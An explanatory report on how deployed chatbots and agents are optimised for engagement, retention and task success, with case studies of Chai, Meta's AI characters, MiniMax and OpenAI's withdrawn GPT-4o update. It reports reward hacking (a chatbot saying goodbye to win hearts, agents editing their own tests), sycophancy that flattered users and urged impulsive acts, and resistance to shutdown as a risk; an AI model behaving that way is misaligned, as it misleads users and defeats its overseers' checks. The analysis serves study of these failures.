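# Optimisation for engagement, retention, reach and task success in deployed AI systems

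## What are deployed AI systems optimised for, and by whom?

A deployed AI system is one that the public or paying customers already use: a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the software that orders a social media feed, a companion app that plays a friend or partner, or an agent that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies keep changing these systems long after release, and they need numbers to choose between changes. Optimisation is the repeated process of altering a system and keeping the changes that raise the chosen number. Optimisation pressure is the push this process gives a system towards higher scores.

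Deployed AI systems are optimised mainly for engagement, retention, reach and task success. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether a product is useful to the person using it. Problems arise when improving the proxy no longer improves the thing it stands for.

### The four targets

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes watched or days active. The term comes from ordinary web design. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) described a set of metrics for Google's product teams called HEART (happiness, engagement, adoption, retention, task success). *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product*, a guide from Google's venture capital arm, GV, suggests the average number of minutes each user spends watching per day as a possible engagement metric for YouTube. Developers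 of companion apps measure conversation instead. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measured engagement on Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, by mean conversation length, which is the total number of messages users sent divided by the number of sessions. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a look back at Microsoft's chatbot Zo, treats both the number of sessions per person and the number of exchanges per session as engagement, and leaves open whether a designer should want long conversations if they lead to fewer conversations later.

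Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period. Chai's developers used day-30 retention, the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Businesses that sell subscriptions or advertising depend on retention, but it is slow to measure. As Irvine and colleagues point out, getting a day-30 figure for a new chatbot requires keeping the same people on the same chatbot for thirty days. Developers therefore use quicker measures, such as conversation length, as a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for value to the user or revenue to the firm.

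Reach is the number of people that a message, post or product gets to. It differs from the number of times a screen displays something. In the example given in Google's *Unique Reach*, a definition for advertisers, a person who sees an ad on a phone, a desktop and a tablet accounts for three impressions and a reach of one. Advertisers, creators and campaigners want reach, but on most large platforms they get it by way of engagement, because predicted engagement decides what the feed displays. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed shows the arithmetic. A model estimates the probability that a given user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering over it. The post's basic score is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

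score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Later steps adjust the score, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed. Anyone who writes for reach on X is in effect trying to raise that score.

Task success means that an AI agent's work is scored as having completed the assignment. For a coding agent, the score often comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether the code produces the expected outputs. Human graders or a second AI model score other agents. The older web version of task success was simpler. GV contrasts YouTube as a whole, where the goal is engagement, with YouTube Search, where people should find the right video quickly and a search with no click afterwards is a sign of failure.

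A single product can fall under several of these headings. Some people use a general assistant for paid work and others use it for company, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy purposes. OpenAI considers both task success and retention in ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, but it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly active users and describes advertising as a natural next step for a service people consult when they are about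 to buy.

### Who does the optimising

A claim that a platform maximises something is hard to assess without knowing which part of the company it describes. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms to separate four levels of goals. The highest level is company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily active users. The second is a single team's goals over six to twelve months, which the team checks against a holdout group of users who never received its new features. The third is the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, usually taken from an experiment of one or two weeks. The lowest is the formula inside the ranking software, which uses quantities like the predicted chance of a click.

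People set the goals at the upper levels, but the formula runs automatically and nobody reviews its individual decisions. The goals at different levels can also conflict. For example, a company may sincerely want long-term satisfaction but still decide which features to launch using two weeks of click data. A published aim, including OpenAI's, is therefore good evidence of what executives want but much weaker evidence of what the training signals favour.

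### From a number to a change in behaviour

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns live users to either the current version of a product or a new one, then compares the two groups' averages on measures such as messages per day. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the change. The test covers only what the company chose to record, and only for as long as it ran.

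Comparing whole versions is slow, so developers also build reward models, which learn to predict ratings or user reactions and are then used to steer or train another model. For its simplest reward model, Chai labelled each chatbot reply 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation ended there. With enough of these labels, a model can estimate how likely a new reply is to keep the user talking. Meta did something similar with heart reactions to its chatbot, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The easiest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, which requires no change to the chatbot itself.

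Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the procedure: the model writes responses to a prompt, the training software rates them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less so. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety as well as whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model that comes out. In the standard form, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training looks for the model π that maximises

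E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and r(x, y) the reward model's score, averaged over many prompts and responses. The KL term measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one training began with, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A small β lets training change the model's behaviour a lot to raise the score. Where a program can check the answer, as with mathematics or code, developers can use the program's result instead of the learned reward model's score.

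### Three loops that go by the name of self-optimisation

People say that an AI system "optimises itself" for engagement or success, and they mean at least three different arrangements.

In product tuning, a company builds several versions, tests them, and keeps the one that scores best. This selection can push a product towards a metric even if no version has learned anything about the metric, just as dark moths can become common on sooty trees without any moth knowing about soot. If people happen to use a slightly more flattering version for longer, the company will keep it, perhaps without anyone noticing the flattery.

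Retraining on users means collecting people's reactions to a model and using them to train it further. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and checks for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor said that releasing a version and gathering the next batch of data took one and a half to two hours. Engineers design the rewards and the checks, but nobody chooses the individual changes in behaviour.

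In self-directed optimisation, the system itself acts to raise its score or improve its abilities. An agent might find and edit the tests that will grade its code, or rewrite its own instructions and tools to do better next time. This can happen within a single task, without any update to the model's weights. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies this situation in models that have not been trained on the task.

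Evidence for one of these loops is not evidence for the others. If a company's A/B tests keep favouring chattier assistants, that shows what the selection process favours, but not that the assistant is trying to prolong conversations. If retraining on user reactions makes a model more effusive, its behaviour has moved towards what users reward, but that doesn't show whether it would tamper with the logs of those reactions if it had access to them. Similarly, an agent rewriting its tests is not evidence of how anyone tunes a companion app. The loops can influence one another, since the metric that decides a company's A/B tests may become next year's reward signal, but each such link needs its own evidence.

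Saying that a system has an "incentive" to do something means only that doing it would raise the score the system is optimised for. It takes an experiment to establish whether the system has learned the behaviour, and measurements on people to establish whether the behaviour has hurt anyone.

### Four messages or ten

If two assistants solve the same problem equally well, but one needs 4 messages from the user and the other needs 10, they score the same on task success while the slower one scores 2.5 times higher on messages per conversation. A company that bases launch decisions on messages per conversation would ship the slower one. OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

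The message count was a reasonable measure at first. People give up on a useless chatbot after a message or two, so among poor chatbots a longer conversation probably indicates a better one. This relation fails once the company selects for length. It is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

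*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can make message count a poor measure of usefulness. If a company tests twenty versions and ships the one with the longest conversations, some of the winner's lead will be luck or padding, because count and usefulness never matched perfectly (regressional). Longer conversations may be more useful between two and eight messages but less useful at forty, where nobody had checked (extremal). If people talk longer because they are satisfied, prolonging their conversations may not satisfy them more (causal). Anyone who knows about the count and has different aims from the company, such as a contractor on a bonus or an AI agent, can inflate it on purpose (adversarial). The extremal form is the worst in practice, since a proxy can look sound in every mild test and fail only when optimised hard.

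*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which optimising a measure too hard does nothing for the real goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. In the example of the two assistants, the six extra messages are useless if only the solved problem counts, but harmful if the user's time counts as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Where very large discrepancies are not especially rare, hard optimisation selects for them and can be counter-productive. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to cases where the discrepancy depends on the goal itself. These results don't rule out every metric, but a raw message count is a poor target for hard optimisation because it can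 keep rising without limit while usefulness does not.

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers have treated it as a practical safety problem since 2016 and have had a formal definition since 2022, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). Wang and colleagues write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy they train on; hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a coding model that splits its work into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. The definition does not require malice, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that qualities missing from an evaluation can stay neglected "without assuming a malicious agent".

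Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies it as reward hacking and gives the example of a financial assistant that advises caution but endorses the risky investment when the client pushes back. The classification fits when user approval is part of the score the system is optimised for.

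### Why this is a safety matter

Manipulation is the most direct worry. If a system's score depends on how people react, it can raise the score by changing their beliefs, moods or habits in ways they would not endorse if they understood what was happening.

Dependence is reliance on an AI system that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other relationships or abilities. Retention metrics can't be used to distinguish dependence from satisfaction, because satisfied users and users who cannot stop both come back on day 30. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report, says that companion apps have tens of millions of users and that the evidence on psychological effects is early-stage.

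Agents optimised for a task score may give users work that passes every check but does not do the job. Agents with access to real computers can also do damage while trying to pass, and several have.

Some systems may also become hard to correct or withdraw. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes self-preservation (attempts to resist being shut down) and power-seeking among the relevant properties. Power-seeking matters because a developer's control limits an agent's power. A system that has been switched off completes no tasks and holds no conversations, so staying on improves its score under many metrics. Correction can also become difficult without any action by the system, because a company has reasons to keep a product running when its revenue depends on it and its customers have grown attached to it.

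## How are chatbots trained to raise engagement?

Companies cannot train a chatbot directly on engagement, because training requires a score for each reply, while whether someone opens an app tomorrow depends on a whole conversation and on much else in that person's life. Developers therefore train on a reaction that a single reply can provoke, and use A/B tests to find out whether people used the product more. Chai, Meta and the Chinese company MiniMax have published accounts of this work. They chose different reactions and had different problems when they optimised for them.

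### Chai's first reward models

In 2023 Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, a small open model they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message and a reward model picked one, so any effect on users came from selecting among replies the chatbot could already write.

Chai ran its tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Its headline results are conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%, though the largest gain in length in the detailed results is about 54%. The retention test ran for thirty days and compared reward models that predicted whether the user would write back, whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one, or both.

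| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Chai normally put a new reward model into a thirty-day test only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, the second reward model in the table would probably not have reached the test, although it kept twice as many extra users as the first. All these figures are relative to a chatbot without a reward model. Chai did not publish the underlying retention rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many additional users stayed.

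A year later, Chai's researchers changed their main objective to time spent per visiting user. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called retention an industry standard that might not match what they cared about. They found that drawing each reply at random from one of three small models gave higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Chai's founder told the podcast Latent Space that the company had also cut a thirty-day feedback loop to about three hours. A three-hour test allows many more rounds of selection, but it can only measure behaviour that appears in that time.

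### Meta and the heart reaction

Han and colleagues at Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and connected to whether people came back. They compared the reactions available in the Meta AI chatbot by checking which ones, on a user's first day, were associated with that user being active again between days 8 and 14. When the share of replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted for how many messages people sent and how many images they generated on the first day.

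This is a correlation. People who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return, in which case getting them to leave more hearts will not make them more likely to return. The scale is also odd, because users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so even a large relative rise in hearts is a tiny fraction of those 10 percentage points.

Meta built the reward model by training a small version of Llama 3 to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. Meta trained it on a million conversations, adding hearted examples until they made up a tenth of the data. The model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chatbot versions that had not been trained for hearts. But it gave low scores to some proper refusals, was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and often gave high scores to farewells.

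Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots, varying only the weight of the heart score relative to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave each chatbot to a random group of users, and each answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
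| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain raised hearts from 1 to about 1.3 per 1,000 messages. If the link with retention were fully causal, this would improve the odds of a user returning by roughly 0.02%. The live test measured hearts, but no retention figures were reported, so there is no direct evidence on whether the increase affected retention.

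In its introduction, Meta describes the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is too favourable to the aggressive version, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. Scores of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentage means little, but the score did fall, and it fell further when hearts were given more weight. On prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, safety violations rose by more than a percentage point even at the smaller weight.

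Training on users' hearts also taught the chatbot to say goodbye. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The aggressive version picked up phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and used them even when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

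This is a clear case of reward hacking in a deployed chatbot, and it worked against Meta's commercial purpose. Meta had chosen hearts because they were linked to retention, but the resulting chatbot tried to end conversations. Han and colleagues did not solve the problem, though they suggest counting the heart score only for replies that also score well on helpfulness. They also found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone is most likely to please users and where it is hardest to judge a reply's quality from a reaction.

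### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

The fullest account of engagement training so far is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026), which describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by the following spring. The stated goal was to raise two measures, engagement breadth and engagement depth.

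Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active:

breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/D) Σ_d Y(i, d) ]

Here n is the number of users in the test group, D is the number of days in the test, and Y(i, d) is 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all:

depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

S(i) is user i's total use over the test, such as the number of messages sent, and A(i) is 1 if that total is above zero. Meta reports the lift, which is the percentage difference between the group with the new model and the group with the old one.

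Suppose that in one week Ana chats every day and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 5, and Carl never opens the app. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 0.38, and depth is 75/2, or 37.5 messages. If Ben stops chatting, breadth falls to 0.33 but depth rises to 70. Depth can rise because light users leave, which is a good reason to report the two together. Depth also averages very unequal amounts of use, so a few people who talk for hours can raise it substantially.

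### Where the reward came from

Meta based its main reward on rankings by trained annotators rather than on raw clicks. The annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Some worked from finished conversations and others chatted with the characters live. Meta threw out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not score replies higher just for being longer or using more of them.

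The reward model learned from these rankings by minimising a standard loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In this formula, x is the conversation together with the character's instructions, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the reply the annotator rejected, and r is the score the reward model assigns. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that y_c is preferred to y_r. If both replies score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones.

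On live-chat rankings collected after its training data, the resulting reward model agreed with annotators only 50 to 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data raised agreement on that batch to between 61 and 67%. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is engaging. When three annotators judged the same replies, training noticeably improved the reward model's accuracy only on pairs where all three had agreed. Meta still got large engagement gains from this signal by refreshing it constantly and testing every version on live users.

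Nie and colleagues also trained separate models on users' own behaviour, to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. They kept two of these models, continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to choose training examples. The chatbot generated several replies to a real user's message, and Meta added the highest-scoring reply to the examples for the next round of training if its score passed a threshold.

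They kept these signals out of reinforcement learning because users' reactions had much the same flaw as the hearts. People gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even if it had made the final answer good. A chatbot trained hard on thumbs-up would learn to flatter users and stop asking clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after its April 2025 update. Approval also varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so a model could predict it by recognising the topic without judging the reply.

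Using annotators removes some of these biases, but the annotators still rank responses by how engaging they are. Meta then judges each new model by whether people use it more.

Reinforcement learning came last in each round. The training software held a real conversation fixed, had the chatbot write the next reply, and used the annotator-trained model to reward that reply. The reward therefore covered only one reply and the A/B test covered seven days, so neither would have detected a habit that took three months to form.

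When Meta used recent conversations with the latest model instead of conversations with earlier models, depth rose by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The gain in depth was larger than the gain from five of the eight released versions.

### What the live tests found, and what happened to version 12

Meta compared a week's use of each of the eight released versions with a week's use of the existing model, typically giving each 10% of traffic. It also recorded a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. It computed this rate separately for conversations with the public and for internal conversations with annotators and staff.

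| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

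Nie and colleagues report that 7 of 8 models improved both breadth and depth, with best results of 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Their detailed figures show that only 6 of 8 did, because breadth fell with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. The two best results also come from different versions. Version 8's fall is well within the margin of error, but only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 made gains on both measures that were clearly larger than chance. Still, the tests were randomised and several of the effects were large, so there is little doubt that Meta's process raised engagement.

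Some of the gain came from images. Version 9 let users ask a character for an image, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, roughly all of that version's improvement. In version 10, the chatbot could send an image without being asked, and Meta names this as the main driver of engagement in that release. The model learned from annotators' judgements when to send an image.

Version 12 had the best reward-model scores yet, beating its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from the public. But a live test showed that real users sent less, with depth falling by 2.9% and breadth unchanged. This is reward-model overfitting, an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from, and reinforcement learning, if pushed far enough, finds replies that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

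In response, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the public and internal figures as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 had a public win rate of 68.1% and produced the largest breadth gain of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. One failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold. The gap between the two win rates looks like the better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

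Fixing the reward model does not remove every unwanted habit. In a separate experiment, Meta stripped emojis from replies before scoring them, so that using emojis could not directly raise a reply's score. The chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of its training conversations, which contained emojis. Meta now cleans the training conversations as well as correcting the scores.

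### What Meta did not measure

Nie and colleagues say the product is for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they did not measure users' well-being, loneliness or dependence. They tracked breadth, depth, benchmark results and many qualities of the replies, including length, tone and needless refusals. The share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, but this does not measure how users felt.

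Unlike Han's team, they also didn't publish rates of safety violations. They say that automatic classifiers screened conversations and that each model had to pass a review by testers trying to break it. Readers can't tell from this whether safety held steady as engagement rose.

In tests where staff mildly provoked the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Users presumably want the characters they design to behave as instructed, so some of the extra use may reflect a better product, though breadth and depth don't measure how much.

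### MiniMax, and what other companies disclose

MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, released a new model for them, M2-her, in January 2026. Like Meta's account, MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* warns against training on raw user reactions. Models trained on unfiltered likes, turn counts or session times drifted towards "clickbait" or towards a bland average that suited nobody in particular. MiniMax therefore has a large team of annotators use the apps as customers would. It adjusts the resulting data for differences between annotators and discards signals from poorly written replies, such as a broken reply that people enjoyed because it was funny. It also stops training when the model's replies start to become less varied, which often happens by the second pass through the data.

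The company came to distrust message counts. It found that session duration predicted satisfaction well and that the number of turns predicted it less well, but it gives no figures and does not explain how it measured satisfaction. Chai had seen a similar weakness in conversation length. Measuring minutes instead of turns may track satisfaction better, but it still rewards a product for keeping people longer.

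Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly by A/B tests. Users with long histories disliked any sudden change in a character's voice, and they complained on social media or switched back to the old model even when the company thought the new one was better. A short test on existing users can therefore penalise an improvement just for being a change, a problem that Meta's account does not mention. MiniMax responded by building an automatic benchmark that checks simulated 100-turn conversations for errors.

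One error that MiniMax's scoring penalises is a lack of "hooks", where a response consists only of description, with no dialogue or opening for the user to reply. A role-play partner who leaves no room to respond is a bad one, but the penalty also makes prolonging the conversation part of how quality is defined. Elsewhere in the same account, MiniMax says it aims to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" as a way of keeping users over the long term. It doesn't report whether engagement or well-being changed after the new model came out.

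Other companies have published less detail. Character.AI runs experiments across all its teams, including the one that trains models after their initial training, according to a customer story from Statsig, which sells the testing software. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* reported that the company credited a rise in engagement to models tuned with feedback from its community. On its *Applied Research* page, Chai Research names monetization and engagement as the metrics that better AI should raise.

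The next step would be to train directly on retention, without an intermediate signal such as hearts or rankings. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated post by engineers working on dialogue models, describes reward models meant to predict whether a user will return the next day or the next week. It also suggests learning the weights on different rewards to maximise seven-day retention, and calls this use of retention experimental. Han and colleagues warned that retention is much harder to model than hearts because it takes a long time to observe and depends on many things besides the reply.

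## Why did OpenAI release a model that flattered its users, and do the same incentives remain?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had used thumbs-up reactions in reinforcement learning, which Meta's researchers avoided because they expected a chatbot trained on them to flatter people. OpenAI released the version because people in a live test liked it and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company has since added such tests, but it still has a commercial reason to prefer models that people come back to, and advertising has strengthened that reason.

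### How the update passed review

OpenAI published an account on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

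An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 1.0. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank reply. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the frank reply's total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering reply's is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72, so training favours the flattering reply. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the real weights or describe what the primary signal measured.

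OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It reported no result for the same model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour tried the model by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. A small number of users received the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

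The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was using people's approval to judge a model it had trained partly on people's approval. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test as well. A live test had exposed the reward model's mistake in Meta's version 12, but OpenAI's live users had the same bias towards flattery as the training signal.

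The testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers, and OpenAI relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance. But neither had led to a test that a new model had to pass before launch.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

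### What employees told The New York Times

OpenAI wrote that test users liked the update, but did not say whether they used ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. The April version, which staff called HH, was one of a handful of candidates in the A/B test. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

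The article gives no figure for the difference, but the claim fits OpenAI's public statement that its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some colleagues asked him at the time why it would matter whether people used the product.

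If the four employees are right, OpenAI selected for user approval twice. The thumbs signal pushed the model towards flattery during training, and the company then chose the candidate that did best with users. This doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, because the candidates differed in other ways, including their recipes for science and coding.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three unnamed employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem there but did not put it in the formal test results. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether executives did not know about the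 problem or overrode the people who had identified it. Either way, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

The model was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic, and it remained the default for months.

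Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases are concerning, but they do not measure the effect of the April update. The updated model, HH, was available for only a few days, the reporters had no comparison group, and people already in crisis may use chatbots more.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack, he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The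 Times does not name anyone who confirmed the memo.

A company's growth goal differs from a reward in training because the company can also meet it with better search, lower prices or more advertising. The goal affects a model's personality only if teams choose between models by how much people use them, which is how HH won, according to the employees. The October message matters mainly because it suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw a less flattering model as a commercial problem.

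### What advertising rewards

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on its free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and would be labelled and shown separately, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also pledged, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

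OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. The pilot reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion on 31 August. In October the company said it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that such a rate extrapolates a recent period to a whole year, so a shopping peak can inflate it.

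OpenAI had promised investors more. Axios reported that the company expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030. On the generous assumption that ads earned revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from January to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion throughout December, they would bring in about $1.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI seems likely to fall well short of its target for the year, which gives it a reason to push harder.

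The forecast for 2030 also assumes 2.75 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in October. OpenAI had reached its first billion later than planned because of growing competition, according to US media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In December the Chinese news site DoNews, relaying a Bloomberg report, reported more than 100 million paying users, or roughly one in twelve.

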